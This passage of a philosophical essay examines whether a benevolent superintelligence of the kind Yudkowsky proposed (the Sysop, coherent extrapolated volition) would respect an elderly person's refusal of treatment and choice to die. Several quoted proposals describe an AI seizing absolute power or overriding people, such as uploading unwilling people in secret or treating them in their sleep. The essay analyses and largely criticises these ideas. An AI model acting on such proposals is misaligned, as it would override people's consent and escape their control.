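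Uncertainty is a better reason than simplicity, which is weak on its own. Yudkowsky had relied entirely on the possibility of an objective morality for a year or two, but by 2001 he considered it only one possibility among others. Designers who do not know what is good for everyone will do less damage if they let each person decide. But this reason no longer holds if the machine later learns what its designers did not know.

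Under his working rule, "volition-based Friendliness", the machine must not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and it should try to do something about them when it sees them happening. It should also try to fulfil people's requests. He applies the rule to uploading in his glossary, where the Sysop would make people superintelligent if they asked, but would refuse a request to upload and upgrade someone against their will.

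However, Yudkowsky called the rule an interim result, not the foundation of Friendliness. He wanted the machine to examine the reasoning behind its instructions and correct its designers' errors. It would have to work out whether he was "massively wrong" about death, whether his opponents were, or whether the question didn't matter because individuals should decide for themselves. Agnes would be safe only if the machine reached the last conclusion or something close to it.

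### A person who asks to age and die

If Agnes were still alive when the Sysop arrived, it would offer her the same choice as everyone else, between uploading with a six-billionth share of the solar system and staying on Old Earth. She could also stay for a while before deciding. Yudkowsky called a person who keeps to human limits and twentieth-century technology when there are alternatives a "pedestrian", a term he credited to Debbie the Roboteer. He wrote that pedestrians are slow and get rained on, but that "You can't just run them over" because they still have rights.

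So Agnes could probably grow old. On whether she could also die, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should be able to interfere with someone who chooses life, and that "in all probability" the same is true for someone who chooses death. He qualified only the claim about death, and he did not say what might change the answer.

Not interfering is also different from helping. Yudkowsky asked, but didn't answer, whether a doctor who ends a terminally ill patient's life at the patient's informed request is unfriendly. Agnes's case doesn't depend on the answer, because she wants only to be left alone. Her neighbour's case is harder, because he stayed on Old Earth to garden by hand and has never said that he wants to die. If his heart fails, his death is arguably involuntary, in which case the Sysop should intervene, but it would need to have asked him beforehand to know whether it may.

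Neither Yudkowsky's discussion of volition nor his account of the Sysop includes a rule about warning people who choose death or making them wait. A warning would fit the rest of the design, because he wanted the machine to follow the spirit of a request as well as its letter, and it could not do that if the person had misunderstood what she was asking for. But the Sysop could probably talk Agnes into anything, so to respect her decision it would have to argue less persuasively than it could.

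A delay also has some support. In one of Yudkowsky's invented dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The best-designed version checks with him first, because waiting ten seconds does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake. By the same reasoning, the Sysop should wait before allowing an irreversible death. This would protect people in a suicidal crisis, who need time and help. But the delay would need a limit. A mind that expected to exist for billions of years might think of another century as a short pause, and if it kept Agnes alive throughout, it would in effect have refused her.

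To refuse openly, the Sysop would need a reason to think that Agnes's consent was not genuine. Yudkowsky discussed a passage in *Diaspora* about a polis that never intervenes without consent. A citizen who goes mad there can spend tens of thousands of years in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose death. Egan describes this as something citizens must accept in order to have autonomy. Yudkowsky added his own questions to the passage, asking how the polis defined consent, whether the citizen had seen the madness coming, and why they had not authorised help in advance. Geoff Smith's 1998 contract would have provided that authorisation. Yudkowsky considered such questions the "fine detail" of Friendliness, but the Sysop's treatment of Agnes would depend on them.

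Yudkowsky (2001) said more about valid consent in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, after Robert Bradbury asked that March about manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and would falsely remember having agreed to it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse. But he also imagined a real woman who accepted that somebody might copy her, modify the copy, use it and erase it, if this made another person a little happier. If she had reached that view through natural growth, without coercion or false beliefs, he saw nothing morally wrong in taking her at her word.

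On this account, whether consent is valid depends on how the person came to give it, and an implanted memory does not count. Agnes's acceptance of death developed over eighty years, so it should count unless the Sysop classes her view of death as a false belief. Yudkowsky's example still goes too far, because a modified copy may no longer want what the original woman wanted. The Sysop should ask the copy before letting anyone erase her.

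### Whether the Sysop is itself coercive

Eugene Leitl (2000) replied to the October 2000 message the same day, writing that if the Sysop was not coercive, he did not know what was. He added that it even persecuted thought crime, and that life under it sounded like "Teletubbyland".

The charge about thought crime has some merit. An upload with enough computing power might create a victim by imagining one in full detail, and Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to stop people from making minds they could torment. The Sysop would have to inspect people's thoughts to tell a cruel fantasy from a suffering person, so protecting imagined victims would mean that no one's thoughts were private.

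Preventing murder is also coercive, but it is not an override because it protects someone else. Leitl's objection is stronger against the Sysop's existence than against its rules. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines before it offers everyone the choice of uploading. Even if Agnes refused to upload, she would have to live with the Sysop, which would keep a presence on Old Earth in case somebody there tried to start a hell polis.

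Yudkowsky considered people who "just plain hate Sysops". He accepted that if their frustration would outweigh that of people in hell polises, there should be several independent civilisations instead. So individual consent would govern what people could do to one another, but whether to have a Sysop at all would depend partly on a comparison of total frustration, and nobody who objected would have a veto.

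His main answer to the charge of dictatorship was that having absolute physical power is different from using it to dominate people. Humans limit each other's power because they evolved a tendency to abuse it, and he argued that a machine without this tendency would not need the same limits. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the Sysop as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

Recent comment on the idea is scarce and mostly hostile. *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a summary of a 2025 blog post by a writer called Axio, describes a talk that Yudkowsky gave to five people at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. The audience was amused but critical, though this is one person's recollection after more than twenty years. Axio's verdict is that a "benevolent dictator is still dictator", even on silicon. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has developed a serious argument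 that supports this verdict. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Yudkowsky's distinction does not answer this, since the Sysop would have that power even if it never used it. He could reply that Agnes already depends on the restraint of armed states, and that the Sysop would at least protect her from them.

The same post accuses Yudkowsky of absolutism, first for wanting one machine to control everything and now for wanting nobody to build a superintelligence. The comparison is weak for Agnes, because a ban would restrict what other people could build without putting a machine in charge of her choices.

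### Permanence and a way out

In the 2001 thread, Jim Fehlinger worried that the Sysop would have to protect its clients forever, and that over so long a time it might change unpredictably. He wondered whether its makers would program it to stop once people no longer needed it.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program it to stop or to be a Sysop in the first place. A Friendly superintelligence would choose the role because it judged this the best way to be Friendly, and would give up the role if that judgment turned out to be wrong. He called the Sysop Scenario his prediction and denied that it was intrinsic to Friendliness. If a catastrophe broke the arrangement, people could leave in a "lifeboat" without a Sysop. Torture and child abuse might then return, but by assumption everyone would otherwise have died.

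This deals with a Sysop that makes an honest mistake and notices it, but not with Fehlinger's worry that the Sysop might change for the worse. In that case, the faculty that should notice the change may itself have gone wrong. The Sysop must also recognise an emergency before Yudkowsky's lifeboats become available.

Fehlinger had also asked whether, in ordinary times, someone could take control of their own computing matter, split off a separate universe and leave everybody else permanently, even to die there. Other questions were whether two friends could leave together and whether all the clients could vote to abandon the Sysop. Yudkowsky's message quotes these questions at the end, with no reply below them.

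His reasons for wanting a Sysop suggest that it could not let people leave with the means to create new minds, because one of them might found a hell polis. But Agnes wants nothing she could use against anyone, and letting her die on Old Earth would not weaken the protection of others. These reasons would therefore give the Sysop less cause to stop her than to stop a healthy explorer who wanted to live beyond its reach.

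Another member, Emlyn, pointed out that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, and asked whether Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far one expected it to decide correctly, not what it would or wouldn't allow. Patients can reasonably trust a surgeon without predicting every cut, because they can judge the surgeon by results and ask for another one. Emlyn had no results to go on, and there would be only one Sysop. Yudkowsky also replaced a question about authority with one about accuracy, as he had in his 1997 argument.

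### "Whether they realize it or not"

In April 2002 the list discussed uploading people who had refused. Lee Corbin quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that any real superintelligence could upload humans without a break. As far as Yudkowsky knew, only Michael Anissimov had talked about doing this to unwilling people, who would then live in a "Pedestrian mockup", a simulation of their old surroundings that used fewer computing resources. Yudkowsky thought this violated Friendliness.

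*Creating Friendly AI* describes a procedure that might make uploading seamless. A microscopic robot enters the brain, studies one neuron until it can predict what the neuron will do, and takes over its work. If robots did this for every neuron in turn, the mind would move from the brain to a machine without losing consciousness. A person's whole brain might be replaced overnight without the person noticing.

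Corbin (2002), in *Definitions of friendliness?*, could not see the objection. He hoped the machine would be so considerate, because everyone would be better off uploaded, "whether they realize it or not". At the very least, he wrote, it would give people a life that seemed the same as their present one, except that it had no chance of ending and probably had fewer red lights on the way to work. In Yudkowsky's description of Anissimov's idea, the reason for uploading people was to save computing resources, which benefits others. Corbin wanted to upload the unwilling for their own good, so his proposal is an override.

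Corbin's phrase could mean that people would not realise they were better off, or that they would not realise anything had happened. If they did not know about the upload, they could not object to it or ask the machine to reverse it. Corbin agreed with Samantha Atkins that the machine should tell everyone the truth unless knowing it would damage them. But the truth would probably most upset those who had refused to be uploaded, so the machine would have a reason to hide it from the people it had overruled.

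His offer also makes little sense for Agnes. A life indistinguishable from her present one would include growing old and dying. She would gain nothing if the simulation let her die, and if it didn't, she would eventually notice the difference because she would be older than any human has ever been.

Corbin also assumed that people survive uploading. Someone might refuse because she thinks the upload would be a copy and she would be dead. If she is right, uploading her kills her, but the copy will remember her life and feel sure of having survived. The more seamless the procedure, the harder the mistake is to discover. A superintelligence might know whether people survive uploading, but nobody could check its answer by asking the uploads.

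### The madman who refuses treatment

Robert Bradbury objected that uploading people without their consent would violate the sixth Extropian principle, self-direction. He thought that some people might prefer to develop on their own into something like the Aristoi, the highly accomplished elite of a Walter Jon Williams novel, and could not do so inside a Sysop. (A stray line in Atkins's reply makes this passage look like Corbin's, but the quotation marks show that Bradbury wrote it.) He added that he had got out of one womb and would not climb back into another without a lot of thought. He wanted to decide for himself whether to upload.

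Atkins (2002) answered him with a comparison. Suppose you meet a madman who will destroy himself and others unless somebody treats him, but who is too mad to agree to treatment. You can treat him, kill him, restrain him or let nature take its course. She imagined a compassionate superintelligence that finds many humans in a similar state. They cannot accept a cure because it would change their sense of self more than they could bear, and they are about to destroy one another and the saner people around them. She asked what the superintelligence should do if it wanted everyone to have time to grow out of the madness.

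Most people would restrain the madman, but largely because he is dangerous to others. The police may stop even a sane man from blowing up a street. Atkins's example combines danger to others, danger to oneself and an inability to consent, and only the last two are relevant to Agnes. Without the threat to others, the example describes someone who will die if left alone and is too ill to consent to treatment. Doctors do treat such patients, but they need evidence of the illness.

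They normally look for it in how the patient decides, using a test of competence like Savulescu's. A man who refuses uploading because he thinks his dead brother sent the robots may fail this test, but a woman who understands the procedure and doubts that she would survive it passes, even if she turns out to be wrong. Atkins's humans may pass too. Wanting to remain who you are is an intelligible reason to refuse a cure, and people who think, as Crocker did, that identity consists in goals and values should take it seriously. If the only evidence that these people are mad is that they refuse, the comparison with the madman is circular.

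Atkins said she would not be surprised if the machine at least kept scans of people, up to date to within a fraction of a second, so that it could bring them back after a disaster. She did not conclude that it should upload everybody, but she thought a simulated world could offer as much freedom as the real one, and might offer more.

A scan intrudes less than an upload, because the person goes on living as before. Many people would be grateful for one after an accident. But the machine would have to decide whether Agnes's death in old age counted as a calamity. If it decided that it did, scanning her would be like den Otter's plan for his relatives, but with much better odds of revival, and it would defeat her choice just as thoroughly. The machine could avoid this by asking people which deaths they wanted it to reverse. It would still have copied Agnes's mind without permission, so it should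 also ask before scanning.

### If the stronger mind sets the standard of sanity

A superintelligence could find fault with anybody's thinking. Agnes has never lived for a thousand years, she probably misjudges small probabilities, and some of her opinions depend on her mood. If competence means understanding a decision as well as the most intelligent mind available, she is not competent to refuse the treatment.

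But then her daughter is not competent to accept it, since her thinking has the same faults. Anyone's consent to upload would be as worthless as Agnes's refusal, so uploading the people who agreed would be just as non-consensual. A machine that used this standard could not claim to respect the volition of people who said yes while correcting people who said no. It would be deciding for all of them, using their answers only as information about how they were likely to feel.

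Doctors avoid this result by requiring only a minimum level of understanding that most adults can meet. Any patient who meets it may refuse treatment, however much more the doctor knows. A Sysop could use the same minimum. It might raise the standard a little for irreversible decisions, or test for specific failures such as delusion or an inability to remember the question. But it would have to apply the same test to people who accepted and people who refused, and keep the standard low enough for ordinary humans to pass.

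Yudkowsky's rules set no such minimum. He expected the machine to work out what valid consent required. In one of his dialogues about faulty designs, an AI explains that its goals should follow not just what its programmer (FP) says, "but what a sane FP wants", and then apologises for having already transformed the Midwest. He meant the dialogue as a warning about how a machine learns its goals, but the AI's reasoning could also apply to a patient. A Sysop that decided what a sane Agnes would want could treat her against her stated wishes and still believe that it was respecting her volition.

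## Acting on what people would want if they knew more

The Sysop of 2001 would have needed people's consent, but the machine itself would have decided which consent was genuine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should start by predicting what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This gives a definite meaning to the claim that Agnes is mistaken, which is that she would choose differently if she were better informed.

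### A diamond in one of two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that it is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, because it holds the diamond. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this second sense his "volition".

He gives four reasons why giving Fred box A would not really help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would later wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known one simple fact, that the diamond was in box B, he would have picked B.

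These reasons normally apply together, but some no longer apply if the person dies. If Agnes turns down the treatment and dies, she will not be disappointed afterwards or wish she had chosen differently. Only the last two reasons could then count against her decision, and both depend on her having wanted something the treatment would have given her.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, describes the aim as a machine that does "what we want it to do and not what we tell it to". But there are many ways to do what Fred wants. Yudkowsky's helper could advise him to ask for B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, or secretly move the diamond into A. It could also let him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. An agent that knew Agnes wanted the treatment could likewise do anything from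 talking to her to treating her in her sleep, and her volition would not determine which of these options was permissible.

### How the extrapolation works

The machine would build a detailed model of a person's mind, alter the model, and predict what the altered version would choose. It might add knowledge, give the model a year to think, or predict what the person would believe after another fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had done more of their growing up together. He included growing up together because people form their opinions around other people, so the model should not predict what someone would want if they had developed alone.

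Becoming the person they wish to be can lead someone to reverse a decision, even if they learn nothing new about the outside world. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

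He measured the reliability of an extrapolation in three ways. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the answer became obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got it and complain if they didn't.

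Yudkowsky recommended that humans extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance, because they are bad at it and have an evolved tendency to meddle. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," others should accept his answer. Yudkowsky recognised exceptions, such as parents and children, and thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie warning him that his wish was dangerous, then granting it because he angrily told it to stop arguing. However, Fred had dismissed the danger, so the example does not show what the genie should do for someone who understands that a wish is fatal and makes it for that reason.

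The precautions the machine should take depend on whether it is steering people or stopping them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The machine should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The machine should therefore give much more weight to what our distant selves would warn against than to what they would tell it to do. If a volition is too chaotic to predict, the machine should leave the question open, consult a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

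One more condition may protect Agnes better than any of these. The extrapolation should include only the desires and parts of her personality that she would want included. She could reasonably object to having a stranger's tastes counted as hers, even if she would become that stranger in three hundred years.

Within two days of writing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about steering and stopping might not belong in the machine's initial design, because they could make a bad design too hard to replace. He left the earlier text in place to show that he was still working on the problem.

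### Three people who accept death

Suppose a machine can carry out the extrapolation for three people of eighty who have all refused the treatment. Walter believes it would keep him frail for centuries. Ines and Agnes both know that it would restore their health, and both think that a life should end. The machine predicts what each of them would choose at increasing distances:

| | Walter | Ines | Agnes |
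|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decision | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| After a short explanation | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| After years of study and argument | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| After three centuries of growth | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Walter is in Fred's position. He wants a healthy life, the treatment offers one, and he has turned it down because of a factual error. Telling him about the error clearly respects him. Treating him in his sleep would give him what he wants but override his decision, and even soft paternalism doesn't permit that when there is time to tell him. If he refused to discuss the treatment and would later be bewildered by his own decline, Yudkowsky would call his volition muddled. But Walter may also refuse because he has sat through enough sales talks, which he has a right to do.

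Yudkowsky did not want the machine to explain things to people. He guessed that if it argued with them, or even displayed its reasoning, it would stop them from developing their own philosophies, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help". Walter would have to hear about the treatment from his doctor. That would work well enough, provided the machine did not treat its own silence as a reason to act on Walter's behalf.

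Ines is the difficult case. She has the facts, and no argument she could follow would change her mind, so under the rule for humans her choice stands. Under the rules for the machine, the answer depends on how one describes the intervention. "Take this treatment for the next three hundred years" is an instruction, so a distant self's support for it should count for little. "Don't die" is a warning against an irreversible loss, like the warning about the cheesecakes, so that support should count for a lot. The paper does not say which description is correct. But the machine could keep Ines alive only by enforcing repeated treatment for three centuries, which makes the intervention an instruction.

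The prediction may also be less clear than the table suggests. Suppose the machine models a hundred ways Ines might develop. In seventy of them she is glad to be alive, and in thirty she wishes she had died at eighty-five. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to leave a question open when the spread is this large. All hundred versions have also had three centuries to get used to living, so they are not a fair sample of what Ines might think about a shorter life.

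Yudkowsky later discussed a similar problem in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on LessWrong. He said that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he did not want a machine to treat that as a reason to give him any. He suggested that the machine should use his *current* values to judge his possible future experiences, including any new desires he might acquire. Ines's case is different, because a long life is not an addiction and growing wiser is a better reason to change one's mind than taking a drug. But if the machine applied this test to her, it would still judge the treatment by her present values, which are against it.

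The machine would also have to ask the older Ines both whether she is glad to be alive and whether she approves of having been treated after she refused. Someone can be glad to play the violin well and still think that her parents should not have locked her in a room to practise. Unless Ines would also endorse the force, her extrapolated volition does not support using it. Even if she would, treating her now remains an override, because the older Ines who approves does not exist yet and will exist only if the machine overrules the present Ines.

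Agnes's volition matches her decision, so the theory supports leaving her alone. A machine that treated her anyway could not justify this as giving her what she really wants, and would have to appeal to something else, such as an objective morality on which her life should continue whatever she would think of it. This protection is strong because it holds however intelligent the machine is and however much it dislikes death.

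This depends on an honest extrapolation. Yudkowsky joked that one could imagine replacing Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition. A designer who was sure that no well-informed person could accept death might build that belief into the procedure without noticing. The machine would then report that Agnes really wanted the treatment, and nobody could refute the report by asking her, because it would describe what she would want if she knew more.

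### Advice from an idealised self

Philosophers had already used idealised selves to explain what is good for a person. In 1986, Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what this informed Lonnie would want him to want. The informed Lonnie considers the actual Lonnie's situation rather than his own, since he may not be thirsty himself.

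Rosati (1995) calls such accounts "Ideal Advisor" views, and groups Railton's with those of Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt. The adviser knows what each possible life would be like and compares them from a "bird's-eye perspective". Loeb (1995) says these theories appeal partly because they tie a person's good to her own motivations, though she might have those motivations only in other circumstances. We can therefore say that Agnes is wrong about her good without appealing to any standard outside her.

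Connie Rosati's main objection is that the adviser may be too different from the person to have any authority over her. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like one. Ines could likewise say that she doesn't have to care what a 380-year-old woman with her name wants for her.

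Kurt Norlin replies that Rosati's argument defeats only accounts that require *full* information. A theory could instead give the adviser everything the actual person is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept that, since she speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Yudkowsky's distances could be limited in the same way. A machine that stopped at short or medium distances would correct Walter and leave Ines alone. Agnes already meets Rosati's conditions, since she is calm and has discussed the treatment with her doctor.

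Another reply appeals to ideals that conflict with a person's present desires. Rosati argued that full-information accounts cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify somebody with the motivations she has now. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) answers that a person's ideals are part of her motivations too. Yudkowsky similarly asked what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Appealing to ideals works for Fred, who already wishes he hated less, but it works for Ines only if she now wishes to become someone who would want to live for centuries.

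Rosati also doubts that an ideal adviser is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, she argues, the adviser would have to lack a settled personality, and without one it could not prefer either life. Norlin thinks her argument shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine.

The philosopher David Sobel raised related objections in the 1990s. An adviser's opinions would change as it learned about each life, so there might be many versions of the adviser that disagree. Comparing two lives properly seems to require living both, but then the first would affect how the adviser experienced the second, and wiping its memory in between would cause other problems. Yudkowsky answered that disagreement among the versions is just spread, and that the best way so far to handle it was Bostrom's parliament, in which the versions would vote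 and bargain. He also thought that a model could compare lives without living them or having to forget anything, though he admitted that the comparison raised difficult questions. A contributor to *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong discussion, pointed out that people already compare whole lives. If Alice lives for one day and spends it reading a good book, while Bob spends his only day being beaten up by baboons, it is easy to say whose life is better. Agnes's choice is much harder, but the example shows that some comparisons are possible.

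Sobel's last objection is the most worrying here, because an agent that followed the adviser could kill someone who wanted to live. An adviser who had known perfection might see an ordinary person's life as many people would see their own future with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky suspected that the objection relied on a quirk of human psychology. Losses typically hurt people 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please them, so an adviser who imagined becoming ordinary again would feel a terrible loss. The actual person has lost nothing and would experience any improvement as a gain. A properly built adviser would know this and judge the person's life by how it affects that person. Another reader added that if the technology can create a perfected version of someone, the obvious advice is to improve the person. This advice is better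 than recommending death, but Agnes may refuse the improvement too.

### Whether everyone else could outvote her

So far the machine has extrapolated one person's volition at a time. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the volitions of everyone alive and acting where they agree, which is what he meant by "coherent". Agnes might therefore have a clear and settled volition to die in old age, while humanity's combined volition might still be to stop her.

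Yudkowsky wrote that, in judging coherence, a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent, and that blocking an agreement should be easier than creating one. Both points favour Agnes, since she cares about her death far more than strangers do. But he gave no formula, and many weak preferences could together outweigh hers. Suppose her wish to be left alone has a weight of 1,000, while a million people each have a preference of weight 0.01 that nobody should die. Their preferences total 10,000, so she loses by ten to one. To protect her, the machine would have to discount people's preferences about other people's lives, and the initial design includes no such rule.

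Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement last updated by Yudkowsky and others in August 2023, suggests how the machine might leave Agnes alone. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, it should prevent the paperclips and let everyone choose a topping. The page also says that bringing people the orange juice they asked for doesn't help them if it is poisonous and they aren't trying to poison themselves, and neither does giving vegetarians pepperoni pizza because they would enjoy the taste. So giving people a benefit that conflicts with their values doesn't necessarily help them. If extrapolated people disagreed about how long to live, each of them could decide individually. But the pizza comparison would not protect Agnes if nearly all of them agreed that nobody should be allowed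 to die.

Yudkowsky's main reason for not simply following each person's own volition was that the choice could not be undone. A combined volition could decide to let everyone go their own way, but a machine that began with separate volitions could never revise the rules between them, so any mistake the programmers had made in those rules would last forever. Den Otter's preference for the mistake that can be undone is similar, but concerns his relatives rather than humanity. Yudkowsky also worried about infants. A six-month-old has no wish to grow into a human adult, so a machine that followed only the infant's volition might turn the infant into something else. That is a good reason to treat infants differently, but it does not apply to Agnes, who has been an adult for more than sixty years.

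He admitted that he had once been a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but was no longer sure. He mentioned that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not", as an example of what might horrify people today about the future. Two years earlier he had said that uploading unwilling people violated Friendliness, but the new design did not forbid it.

Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky he was uncomfortable with this because the combined volition could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can only learn about inalienable rights from the people who believe in them, and that a programmer who wrote a bill of rights into the machine would be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He guessed that the combined volition would adopt its own bill of rights. But writing in a right to refuse treatment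 doesn't seem like taking over the world, since it gives the programmer no power over anyone and only limits what the machine may do.

He did consider a safeguard called the Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off. This might stop a horrifying future, but the judge could not amend the outcome. Faced with a world that had abolished war, disease and hunger but forbade anyone to die, the judge would have to accept or reject all of it, and Agnes's case would be only a small part of that decision.

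Arbital adds a check in case most people turn out to be selfish. The project's contributors would accept or reject the result through their combined volition. If they rejected it, the machine would start again without the parts of anyone's extrapolated wishes that would lead them, given unchecked power, to ignore other people's wishes and welfare. This would exclude such wishes in tyrants and torturers, but it might not exclude den Otter's wish to freeze his relatives, which came from caring about them.

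In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one way to combine volitions. In Bostrom's original parliament, the delegates bargain knowing that a random member becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 99 per cent of people would create a world worth 1 to everybody else, and 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100. A random dictator is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the majority on average, so they would do better to give the 1 per cent everything and settle for a future worth nothing to themselves. This risk is especially serious for anyone who wants to be free to die, because nobody could escape a hell that forbade death. Yudkowsky concludes that people who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, should not try to implement the theory. Arbital recommends it only for a later machine, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate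 danger.

### Predicting people or asking them

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticised both of Yudkowsky's designs. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that words such as "good" and "mistaken" had no rigorous definition, so whoever built the machine could define them to suit themselves. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he accepted that the new theory removed this ambiguity but doubted that it would work. He thought people's predicted wishes would probably never converge, so the machine would decline to act while other groups went on building their own superintelligences. He also called it inconsistent to assume that other people's machines would mistake tiny smiley faces for human happiness while Yudkowsky's would recognise a human scream.

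If Hibbard is right about convergence, the project fails in its larger aim, but Agnes may be better off, because a machine that found no agreement about death would have no mandate to stop her from dying.

Hibbard also objects to calculating a "final" volition in advance, and would prefer the machine to keep interacting with people and learning from how happy they are. The objection is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky described his proposal only as a starting point and hoped that people would eventually grow wise enough to vote directly. But Hibbard's alternative has an advantage in individual cases. A machine that keeps asking can find out whether Walter changes his mind when he hears the facts, and can ask Agnes again next year, so it does not have to rely on predicting their answers.

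### Better rules and a machine that recedes

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes himself as strongly individualistic. His most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He imagines that a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when nobody needed it any more. He adds that he must not program this preference into the machine, because it is only his own.

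Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had described such a machine as a god that would rule everyone. He replied that the description was fair only if the fact that humans now age and die is also "a malevolent God to rule us all". In 2004 he had already used ageing as his example of a background rule he would like to change.

A change of background rules could take away Agnes's choice without anyone giving her a treatment. If human bodies stopped declining, growing old would be as impossible for her as floating off the ground is now. The rule's designers might never have thought about her, but if they heard her objection and kept the rule for her own good, they would be overriding her. The comparison with nature would not excuse them, because they would have chosen this rule, while nobody chose the old one. They could avoid overriding her with a rule that people age only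 if they want to, which is hardly more complicated.

Hanson thought many people would regard an attempt to build this machine as an act of war. He thought the desire for a fair procedure was still Yudkowsky's own, however abstract, and that others had not agreed to live under such a procedure. Yudkowsky answered that someone who offers to cut a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. He is right about that, but Agnes is not asking for a larger share, and a fair procedure for dividing things may still be the wrong way to decide what happens to her body.

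### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific power to determine the values of everyone who came later. He called the few people who would use this power the "conditioners". Lewis compared a Roman father who sincerely teaches his son that it is good to die for one's country to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father teaches this only because the belief is useful, he is more like a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis concluded that without an objective morality that binds both ruler and ruled, shaping people's values is tyranny.

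In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky's programmers noticeably resemble Lewis's conditioners. The resemblance remains even if the programmers refer the decision to humanity, because the people alive now would still be shaping the future according to their own preferences. But he thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Creating a person who will love joy takes nothing from that person, whereas breaking into the house of someone who loves paperclips and altering her brain changes values she already has and wants to keep.

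Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people who already exist consent, understand what they are agreeing to, and can decline. He also thinks the method matters, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his neurons. None of this depends on whether morality is objective. Even if there were a set of true values, that alone would not permit anyone to pin people down and reprogram them until they accepted it.

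Extrapolating what Ines would think is not conditioning, because it doesn't change her brain, but keeping her alive against her will until she thinks it comes much closer to conditioning. Carlsmith also argues that people's values are not fully formed, and that their friends, experiences and choices continue to shape them. There may therefore be no fact yet about what Ines would want after three hundred years, because she could become many different people. A machine that picked one of them and acted on that person's wishes would be choosing Ines's values for her.

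## Weighing happiness against choice

Yudkowsky's 2004 theory starts from what people would want, so happiness matters in it only if people would want to be happy. Other transhumanists started from happiness itself and then had to decide what to do about people who turn it down.

Tomas's wife died three years ago, and he still grieves for her. A clinic offers him a free, safe treatment that would end his grief and prevent any later suffering, while leaving his memory and intelligence as they are. He understands the offer and would pass any reasonable test of competence. He refuses because he thinks missing her is part of loving her.

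Many people share his reluctance. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports a poll for a BBC television series in which 72 per cent of people would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. Yet 81 per cent wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. Some of those who would refuse the drug may distrust drugs, whereas Tomas objects to the result.

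### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

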